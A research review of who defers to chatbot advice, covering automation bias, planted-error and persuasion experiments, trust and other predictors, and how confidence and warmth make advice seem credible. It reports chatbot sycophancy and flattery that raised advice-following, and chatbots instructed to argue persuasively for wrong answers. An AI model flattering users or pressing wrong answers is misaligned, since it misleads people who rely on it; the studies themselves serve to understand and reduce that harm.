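# Who defers to chatbot advice, and whether AI systems should adjust to vulnerable users

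## What deference to a chatbot is and how it is measured

Chatbots are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of their answers. People ask them whether a symptom matters or whether to leave a job or a partner, questions they might once have taken to a doctor or a friend. Many say they do what the chatbot suggested. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

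Deference means adopting a chatbot's answer or recommendation with little or no independent checking. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day and checks every reply is a heavy user but does not defer. Someone who asks only once a year, about a drug dose, defers if they take the dose without checking it. Whether deference causes harm depends on what the chatbot said, and deferring is not in itself a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a large analysis of conversations with Claude, notes that children appropriately defer to their parents. Its concern is deference that leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to act against their own values.

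Measuring trust is a poor way to measure deference, because trust is an attitude and deference is a behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people rely on a system not only because they trust it but also to save time or effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026) of how researchers measure reliance, describes someone who trusts a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice.

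### Automation bias

Psychologists studied deference to machines well before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA to learn why cockpit computer aids seemed to create new errors while preventing old ones. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study of airline pilots, described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...".

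The definition covers two errors: acting on a wrong instruction (an error of commission) and failing to act because no warning came (an error of omission). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events.

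Participants obeyed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid helped them overall, as they handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found that telling people they must verify each directive made no reliable difference. Teaching them about the two errors by name reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

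The same pattern appears outside aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which software that warns about unsafe prescriptions cut errors by 58.8% when it worked correctly and raised them by 86.6% when it did not.

Users can make both errors with chatbots. A user with chest pain makes the first if he accepts a wrong suggestion of heartburn despite signs of another cause. As an example of the second, a user might ask for a running plan and mention in passing that she fainted last week. The chatbot writes the plan without commenting on the fainting, so she assumes it is safe to run. Errors of the second kind are much harder to count in an open conversation because nobody has a list of what the chatbot should have mentioned, whereas Skitka knew exactly which events the aid should have announced.

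### The weight of advice

A cockpit aid tells the pilot to do something or says nothing. Where advice is a matter of degree, psychologists use the judge-advisor experiment. The participant, who plays the judge, makes a numerical estimate, perhaps of the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, which can be a person, a group or an algorithm, and may revise the first figure. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between first estimate and advice that the judge moves:

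weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 145, the judge has moved 45 of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 45/60, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Source credibility (how expert and trustworthy a source seems) therefore affects how far people follow advice, even when they know nothing about the adviser beyond the description.

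Whether a weight of 0.75 is too high depends on the correct answer. If the true distance is 150, the judge has cut an error of 50 to 5. If it is 100, the judge has moved away from a correct answer. Over many questions, the best weight depends on who tends to be more accurate. Suppose the judge's and adviser's errors are independent, average zero, and have variances J and A. At weight w, the final estimate has an error variance of (1 − w)²J + w²A, which is smallest when w = J/(J + A). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, J is four times A and the best weight is 0.8.

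By that standard, people often defer too little. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. They compared the participants' final answers with the best possible performance given the same information. Participants gave their own judgements too much weight and fell furthest short of that benchmark with the better advisers, even in an experiment where they were told each adviser's record.

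This contrasts with the behavior of the students who obeyed a faulty cockpit aid. One plausible reason is that judges in these experiments commit to an answer before they hear the advice, and so have something to defend, whereas the students were busy with another task when the aid's message arrived. People who ask a chatbot about a subject they have not thought through look more like the students, and the formula cannot be applied to them because they have no first estimate. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. This can easily happen with chatbots because they are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

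### Why researchers plant wrong answers

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. For choices that are not numbers, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out measures that distinguish these. The crudest, the agreement fraction, is the share of all decisions that match the system's, including those the person would have made anyway. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer.

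Even the switch fraction mixes good switches with bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user disagrees with a chatbot 20 times. The chatbot is right in ten of these cases, and the user switches in nine of them. The user is initially right in the other ten, but switches in seven. The switch fraction is 16 out of 20, or 0.8. Counting the two groups separately shows that the user accepts good advice 90% of the time but rejects bad advice only 30% of the time.

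To make that split, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and have enough wrong ones to analyze. Ordinary use provides neither, so they plant errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random and with equal confidence.

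People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. The comparison with people working alone matters because many would have reached the planted wrong answer unaided. A simple count of how often people "followed" that answer would wrongly attribute those mistakes to the chatbot. Participants opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles, so the follow rate is much higher among those who asked than among everyone who could have.

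Experiments with planted errors give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but they are less realistic. A puzzle has a correct answer and low stakes, while Ibrahim and colleagues observe that there is often no benchmark for judging answers about life choices and ethics. Researchers also cannot ethically give dangerous advice to someone in crisis, so this method is least able to study the people of most concern. And a chatbot that is wrong about half the time is a worse adviser than the ones people actually use. Deferring to a system that is nearly always right may be sensible, and Shaw and Nave themselves call the habit "not inherently irrational". But catching the rare mistake takes knowledge the user may lack. In *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025) describe the paradox that to reliably avoid being misled, one must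 already have the correct answer.

### Asking people, and reading their chats

Researchers can use surveys to study decisions that experiments cannot cover, by asking people whether they followed a chatbot's advice about a job or a marriage. But the answers are unreliable, because people both overstate and understate how much they defer.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human's, by 0.91 of a standard deviation. Yet the advice had no clear effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person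 and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the explanation may be that the AI gave people little to defer to. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. When advisers named a sum, the AI and the humans both suggested about £36 on average. When asked the same question with no prior conversation, the model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. The result does not rule out that chatbots can influence donations. Maier and colleagues rate their evidence for no difference as weak to moderate, and an adviser that pressed its own view might have had more effect.

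Pilots, by contrast, have underestimated their own deference to a computer. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which the crew-alert display falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, but on a questionnaire afterwards they wrote that such a message, without other signs of fire, was not enough to act on.

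Chat logs record what people typed at the time, so they don't rely on memory. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest on four-step scales from "none" to "severe" for behaviour such as confirming a user's delusion or taking over a user's personal decisions. Over 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, because it counts the two as agreeing even when the model chooses "severe" and the human chooses "moderate".

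The larger gap in the logs is that they don't show what users do after a conversation ends, so Sharma and colleagues could mostly rate only the potential for harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%, typically because the user came back and said so. They regard these figures as a likely lower bound, since most people who regret following a chatbot have no reason to return and report it. But classifier mistakes could also make the figures too high. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would produce more false cases than the total reported.

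### Susceptibility and vulnerability

Susceptibility is how likely a person is to follow advice, including bad advice. Suggestibility is the tendency to take on information that someone else introduces in questioning or conversation, so it concerns beliefs more than advice. Vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state that makes a person more likely to be harmed. Vulnerable people are not necessarily the ones who defer most, as an example with invented numbers shows.

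A group that defers less to a chatbot can still act on bad advice more often if it receives more of it. If group A receives bad advice in 0.1% of its conversations and follows it 80% of the time, it will act on bad advice in 80 of every 100,000 conversations (0.08%). If group B receives bad advice in 0.5% of its conversations and follows it 60% of the time, it will do so in 300 (0.30%), almost four times as often. Researchers who ran a planted-error experiment, giving both groups the same wrong answers, would have concluded that A was the group to worry about.

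The gap widens further if mistakes hurt people in B more. If acting on bad advice injures one person in ten in A and one in two in B (again invented figures), the 80 cases in A lead to 8 injuries and the 300 in B to 150. Heavier chatbot use would multiply the total again. A group's harm therefore depends not only on deference but also on how much its members use chatbots, how often the advice is bad and how badly a mistake hurts them.

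The Claude logs give some reason to keep the terms separate in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for distorted beliefs and actions, which is relevant to how often such users receive bad advice. Among conversations with that potential, signs that a user had adopted the belief or taken the action were most strongly associated with treating the chatbot as an authority and being emotionally attached to it. Both findings are correlations, and the same model rated the user's state and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation may have raised both scores.

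## How often people follow chatbot advice, and which traits predict it

In the first of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, gave right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. They opened the chat on 54.4% of the puzzles it got right and 52.8% of those it got wrong. When they opened it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

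That follow rate overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. Out of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, participants opened the chat and adopted its answer on about 42, but they solved only about 14 fewer than people working alone.

People accept wrong answers about as often in a quite different task. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers from 69 countries whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. One myth was that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, participants could reveal an answer that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Six of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants looked at only 30% of the answers. When they looked at a wrong one, they agreed with it 77% of the time, while those who didn't look gave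 the same wrong answer 43% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because people looked when they were least sure.

Time pressure did not make people follow the chatbot more. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. The timed group followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6% for the untimed group, and opened the chat no more often. They followed correct answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), and when they rejected a wrong answer, they more often failed to solve the puzzle themselves. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the last two differences.

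### Pay and feedback

Participants in a psychology experiment have little reason to check an answer carefully, but Shaw and Nave gave some of them a reason in their third experiment. About half of the 450 people recruited online earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not simply more suspicious.

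The chatbot's mistakes still lowered their success rate considerably. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. Pay and feedback raised the success rate from 42.4% to 64.2% on that puzzle, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered success by about 12 percentage points without pay and feedback, and by about 19 with them. That increase could easily be due to chance, because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, whether or not they had a faulty chatbot.

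Because these participants received pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied only the pay in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an Italian animation, and used a model that nearly always answered these questions wrong. In the unpaid groups, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI's advice must have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

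Financial incentives helped only a little. In one of the experiments, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for "I don't know", with a reminder on every question. Among participants with the AI, those playing for money consulted it on about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who were not, and got 16% right instead of 11%. People without AI got about 27% right with or without the incentive. Even when playing for money, participants with the AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Larger stakes might have more effect.

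Feedback has a bigger effect, although it can increase deference as well as reduce it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot that was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In one experiment, the chatbot was either right on the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were on average 95% confident in that answer.

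Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 21% gave in to the chatbot's wrong answer on the fifth question if it had been wrong before, and 67% did if it had been right. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to judge the chatbot by its record, which protected them from one that was always wrong but left them more exposed to the first mistake of one that had always been right. People using a good chatbot today are closer to the second situation.

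Outside the laboratory, feedback on advice is often late or missing. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice take a long time to appear and depend on many other things, and that some personal questions never get a definite answer. Someone who leaves a job because a chatbot suggested it cannot find out what would have happened had they stayed.

### Traits in the puzzle experiments

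After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants filled in questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, or how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. According to the paper's abstract, people with more trust in AI, less need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence showed more "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The individual experiments gave more mixed results.

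In Study 1, trust and fluid intelligence both had large effects. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47, which would raise someone's rate of following wrong answers from 80% to about 93%. Each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied the odds by 0.23, which would lower that rate from 80% to about 48%. Need for cognition had no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice they had asked for. However, people who scored high on it opened the chat less often and solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. People with a high need for closure, a dislike of leaving questions open, followed the chatbot more, though only Study 1 measured this trait.

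In Study 2, trust again predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, and each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not predict it, but this analysis combined correct and wrong advice. If people with high fluid intelligence accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two effects would cancel out, so the result does not contradict Study 1. Shaw and Nave also found lower need for cognition among people who opened the chat at least twice than among those who opened it less often. That test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom in a study of 485 people, which suggests that it counted each person several times and so overstated the certainty of the result. A separate regression found only a weak trend in the same direction (p = 0.10).

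The main text gives no separate trait results for Study 3. The abstract's summary matches an analysis that pools the three experiments with a small online sample (1,372 people in total). All three traits predicted how strongly a person's success depended on the chatbot being right, although the evidence for need for cognition was fairly weak (p = 0.03). Shaw and Nave also compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, and all three traits predicted which group a person was in. That comparison leaves out people who rejected the answer but made a different mistake. It therefore partly measures skill at puzzles, so fluid intelligence would look protective even if intelligent people were as inclined to defer as anyone else.

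Another weakness of the finding on trust is that participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, and someone who has just followed its advice several times may report trusting it for that reason. Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people before the task how often chatbots give correct information. Participants who answered "usually" or "always" had about 1.3 times the odds of looking at the AI's answer, and 1.4 times the odds of reporting heavier reliance on it afterwards. These effects are smaller than Shaw and Nave's.

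Mei and colleagues mainly studied buckpassing, the habit of leaving decisions to other people. They measured it with a standard questionnaire that included items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." Participants who scored high looked at the AI's answer for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. High scorers also spent less time reading the AI's explanations and said they had relied on the AI more. Teenagers and people with less schooling tended to score higher.

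It is unclear whether buckpassers defer more to what they read. Among people who looked at wrong answers, those who scored high on buckpassing did slightly worse than those who scored low, but the difference was not reliable, so the experiment doesn't establish that buckpassing predicts worse decisions. Buckpassing did predict quicker reading and heavier use of the AI, though its link with looking at the AI's answer became borderline (p = 0.06) once Mei and colleagues accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI.

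### Advice about health, work and relationships

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on personal advice, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

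About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The difference suggests that people take advice about their problems more seriously than tips about their hobbies. But the high figure for hobbies makes the 75.6% less striking, since many suggestions are easy to follow. Neither figure shows how many people did something they would not otherwise have done, because a person who would have gone for a walk anyway can truthfully report having followed advice to go for one.

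Luettgau and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to emphasize safety more, or to give more concrete advice, made no clear difference to how many people followed its advice. Personalizing the chatbot with the participant's demographic details and answers to questionnaires about the problem raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The personalized chatbot did not give more advice, so a likely explanation is that its advice fit the person's situation better. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that commercial chatbots could have a larger effect because they can draw on months of earlier conversations.

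People followed advice most often for problems of intermediate severity and least often for problems they rated very severe, though 62% said they had followed it even for those. They were also not clearly less likely to follow advice that an AI model, after reading the transcripts, judged to be more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not adjust their reliance to the stakes.

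That is less worrying because little of the advice was bad. An automated filter checked each message for harmful advice and had the model rewrite any that it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything the model wrote had been potentially harmful. Following advice on a serious problem can also be sensible, since the best advice may well be a serious step, such as seeing a doctor. This trial resembles the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiment on which the chatbot was right, so it can't show how many people would have followed the chatbot if it had been wrong.

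Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice, though the results for age and experience only just rule out no effect. Education and gender made no clear difference. Participants followed advice more often when they found it surprising or when the chatbot had flattered them. The flattery result comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran afterwards. These are all correlations, and Luettgau and colleagues note that people's traits also shape what they ask, and so what advice they get. For example, believers might bring up problems that are easier to act on.

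The trial's main weakness is its reliance on self-report. People who said they had followed the advice also reported larger gains in well-being, but this link was at least as strong among those who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it. Overall, discussing a personal problem brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with discussing a hobby. Similarly, in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated an AI's advice as highly convincing but did not clearly change what they gave.

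The trial also covered only one conversation per person. The researchers recruited from the general population rather than from psychiatric patients or people in crisis, and they told participants to treat the advice with caution. Someone who consults a chatbot every night for months, or while in acute distress, may respond quite differently.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that people would resist advice from a machine, but its findings appear to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people rely less on an algorithm than on a human, notably after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from a person. Fu and Hanaki (2024) review this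 literature in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* and conclude that neither is a fixed bias. One of the studies they review found more aversion in subjective tasks than in objective ones, which suggests that people would be warier of a chatbot's advice about their marriage than of its arithmetic.

In their own experiment, Fu and Hanaki had students estimate how much of a news article was written by a human and how much by an AI. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4, another student or a linguist, and could revise their own. They gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 and linguists than to advice from other students, but comparing GPT-4 with linguists gave different results in two rounds of the experiment. The task favors the chatbot, since people might reasonably expect an AI to recognize AI writing.

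In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed questions live with either GPT-5 or a human adviser (another participant), without being told which. Overall, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The gap was present in the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record. About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, but this made no clear difference to whether they were persuaded, so a simple preference for machines is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-5 probably had more relevant knowledge than the human advisers, and its messages were about four times as long.

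The same experiment shows what looks like aversion. All participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of them if it had been right every time before, but only 55% if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which do not reliably differ. A poor record therefore reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness far more than a person's, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted, but the chatbot remained at least as persuasive as the humans.

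Aversion is hard to find in studies of chatbots partly because people lose confidence in an AI when they see it fail, and without feedback they seldom see it fail. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to start high and fall as evidence of mistakes came in. Luettgau and colleagues also report no sign of aversion, but their trial had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have followed a friend or a counselor more readily.

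### Which predictors hold up

Trust in AI is the best-supported predictor. It predicted following advice in both of the Shaw and Nave experiments that reported trait results separately, and Mei and colleagues' measure of trust, taken in advance, predicted both use and self-reported reliance. None of these studies manipulated trust, however, so it may partly reflect something else, such as past success with chatbots. Experienced users followed more advice in the UK trial, which could fit that explanation.

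People who feel sure of their own knowledge consistently defer less. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adviser changed participants' minds less often when they had been more confident in their first answer. In the nutrition task, people who rated their knowledge as average had about 1.8 times the odds of looking at the AI's answer as people who rated it above average. But confidence helps people only when it is justified. Jones and colleagues deliberately included questions that participants had answered confidently but wrongly, and participants who resisted the chatbot's correct advice on those questions kept their wrong answers.

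The evidence on need for cognition is moderate. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on it were best able to resist persuasion, which is consistent with Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis. However, neither of the two puzzle experiments with separate results showed an effect on whether people followed advice. The evidence on fluid intelligence comes only from Shaw and Nave. The evidence on religious belief and buckpassing also comes from one study each, and for buckpassing it is more about using chatbots than deferring to them.

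Age is the only demographic trait whose effect went in the same direction in more than one study, and the effects are small. Younger people followed more advice in the UK trial. In the nutrition task, a 50-year-old's odds of looking at the AI's answer were about 0.64 times those of a 20-year-old, other things being equal. More education did not clearly make people less likely to use AI advice. It made no difference in the UK trial, and in the nutrition task people with graduate education had nearly twice the odds of consulting the AI as those with a high school education or less.

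Circumstances often mattered more than these traits. People who scored high and low on buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, differed by 8 percentage points in how often they looked at the AI's answer. Telling students the correct answer after each conversation cut the share who gave in to a consistently wrong chatbot from 48% to 21%.

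## What makes a chatbot's advice seem credible

Trust in AI is the best-supported predictor of deference, but some of that trust is a response to how a particular chatbot writes and behaves. The concept of source credibility helps explain this response by separating two judgments. Perceived expertise is the belief that a source knows the right answer, and perceived trustworthiness is the belief that it will give that answer honestly. A patient might consider a surgeon an expert but suspect that she recommends operations because they pay well. He might also trust his sister to be honest but doubt that she knows the right dose of a drug.

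People can also judge advice by whether its facts and reasons hold up. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. But judging content takes knowledge and effort, and someone who doesn't know how two medicines interact can only judge a warning about them by who gives it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's view of their own abilities, cites evidence that the source alone can sway people. Klingbeil and colleagues found that knowing advice came from an AI could make people over-rely on it in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had.

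Chatbots make it harder to separate the content of advice from its source. A compliment or a confident tone is part of the message but gives no reason to think the advice is right. Readers can still take it as a clue to what sort of adviser the chatbot is.

### Fluency and confidence

Readers may take fluent, coherent writing as a sign that it is true. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite two studies that fit this idea. Anderl and colleagues found that people consider information more credible, and are worse at detecting its mistakes, when it comes as a conversation rather than as static text. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, several participants called a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Neither result isolates fluency, since a conversation differs from a web page in many other ways.

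Confidence is a related cue. People show how sure they are through tone of voice, facial expression and hesitation, most of which a text chatbot lacks. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, reports seven experiments in which a total of 506 participants watched humans and AI systems make decisions and rated how confident each seemed. They rated the AI as more confident than the human even when the two behaved identically. The illusion appeared for visual judgments and general knowledge questions, but was weaker when the task was to identify emotions.

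Colombatto told HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that participants also saw more confidence in agents that answered quickly or seemed to find the question easy. Speed is some guide to a person's certainty, but a chatbot can write a wrong paragraph as fast as a right one. The experiments measured how confident the AI seemed, not whether anyone followed its advice, so they only begin to explain why people defer to it.

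Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when an AI states its confidence. People found the system more useful when it expressed high confidence, and also when its confidence matched its accuracy. When it expressed less confidence than its accuracy warranted, they tended to reject correct advice. Telling a chatbot to hedge everything would therefore lead users to reject good advice along with the bad.

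An AI's confidence can also influence its users' confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments rose and fell with the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. Jones and colleagues found that people who are sure of their first answer are harder to persuade, but some of that certainty may come from an earlier conversation with a chatbot.

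None of this evidence shows which users are most affected. Colombatto and Fleming's abstract mentions comparisons between agents and between tasks, but not between kinds of observer. The abstract by Fregosi and colleagues mentions no comparison between kinds of user.

### Warmth

Social psychologists have long argued that people judge each other on two dimensions, competence and warmth. Competence corresponds closely to perceived expertise. Warmth suggests good intentions, so a friendly chatbot might gain trust without seeming any better informed.

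Yazan and colleagues tested this in conditions close to ordinary searching. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one, which gave the same answers in friendlier language, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!". Everyone could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

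Checking the chatbot's answers was mostly a personal habit. Using ordinary websites, 82 participants checked its answers to all six questions, 63 checked none, and the rest checked some. About 28% of participants opened no outside source, not even another AI tool. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer clearly affected whether people checked.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. But Yazan and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, measured trust only after the task, so people who checked other sources may have reported less trust because they had found the chatbot's mistakes.

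Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. One likely reason is that the researchers chose questions on which online sources disagree and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone looking for confirmation could easily find it. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall. Knowing AI terms such as "hallucination" didn't predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but it helped them reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

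The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would agree about two thirds of the time. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth, and four of them cited it as a reason not to trust it.

This evidence is only suggestive. The effect on wrong answers was only moderately clear statistically (p = 0.03), and people's accuracy on those questions was not reliably lower. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth mattered when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Participants also saw only a mild difference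 in warmth between the two chatbots, rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the other 5.7.

The chatbot's perceived expertise mattered more than its warmth. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were far less likely to agree with its answer, so they rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. The study examined whether checking and agreement varied with users' trust and knowledge of AI. But it didn't test whether warmth swayed some users more than others, and the analysis left out age and education.

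### An outgoing financial adviser

Both chatbots in the trivia experiment gave the same answers, but giving a chatbot a whole personality can also change its advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an investment adviser that ran on a small Llama model, one instructed to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and reserved.

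The 31 participants in the analysis played investors whose goals the researchers had described, such as a cautious planner who wants steady dividends. With each of the two advisers, participants discussed four stocks and then ranked them by how much they wanted to invest. The researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.26 after talking to the conscientious adviser and 0.12 after talking to the extroverted one.

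Participants nevertheless preferred the extroverted adviser. They rated their willingness to use it at 5.5 out of 7, and the conscientious one at 4.9. They scored the two almost identically on knowledge of the stocks, so the extroverted adviser's appeal did not come from seeming more expert. Participants whose goals both advisers had understood reasonably well also felt more content relying on the extroverted one.

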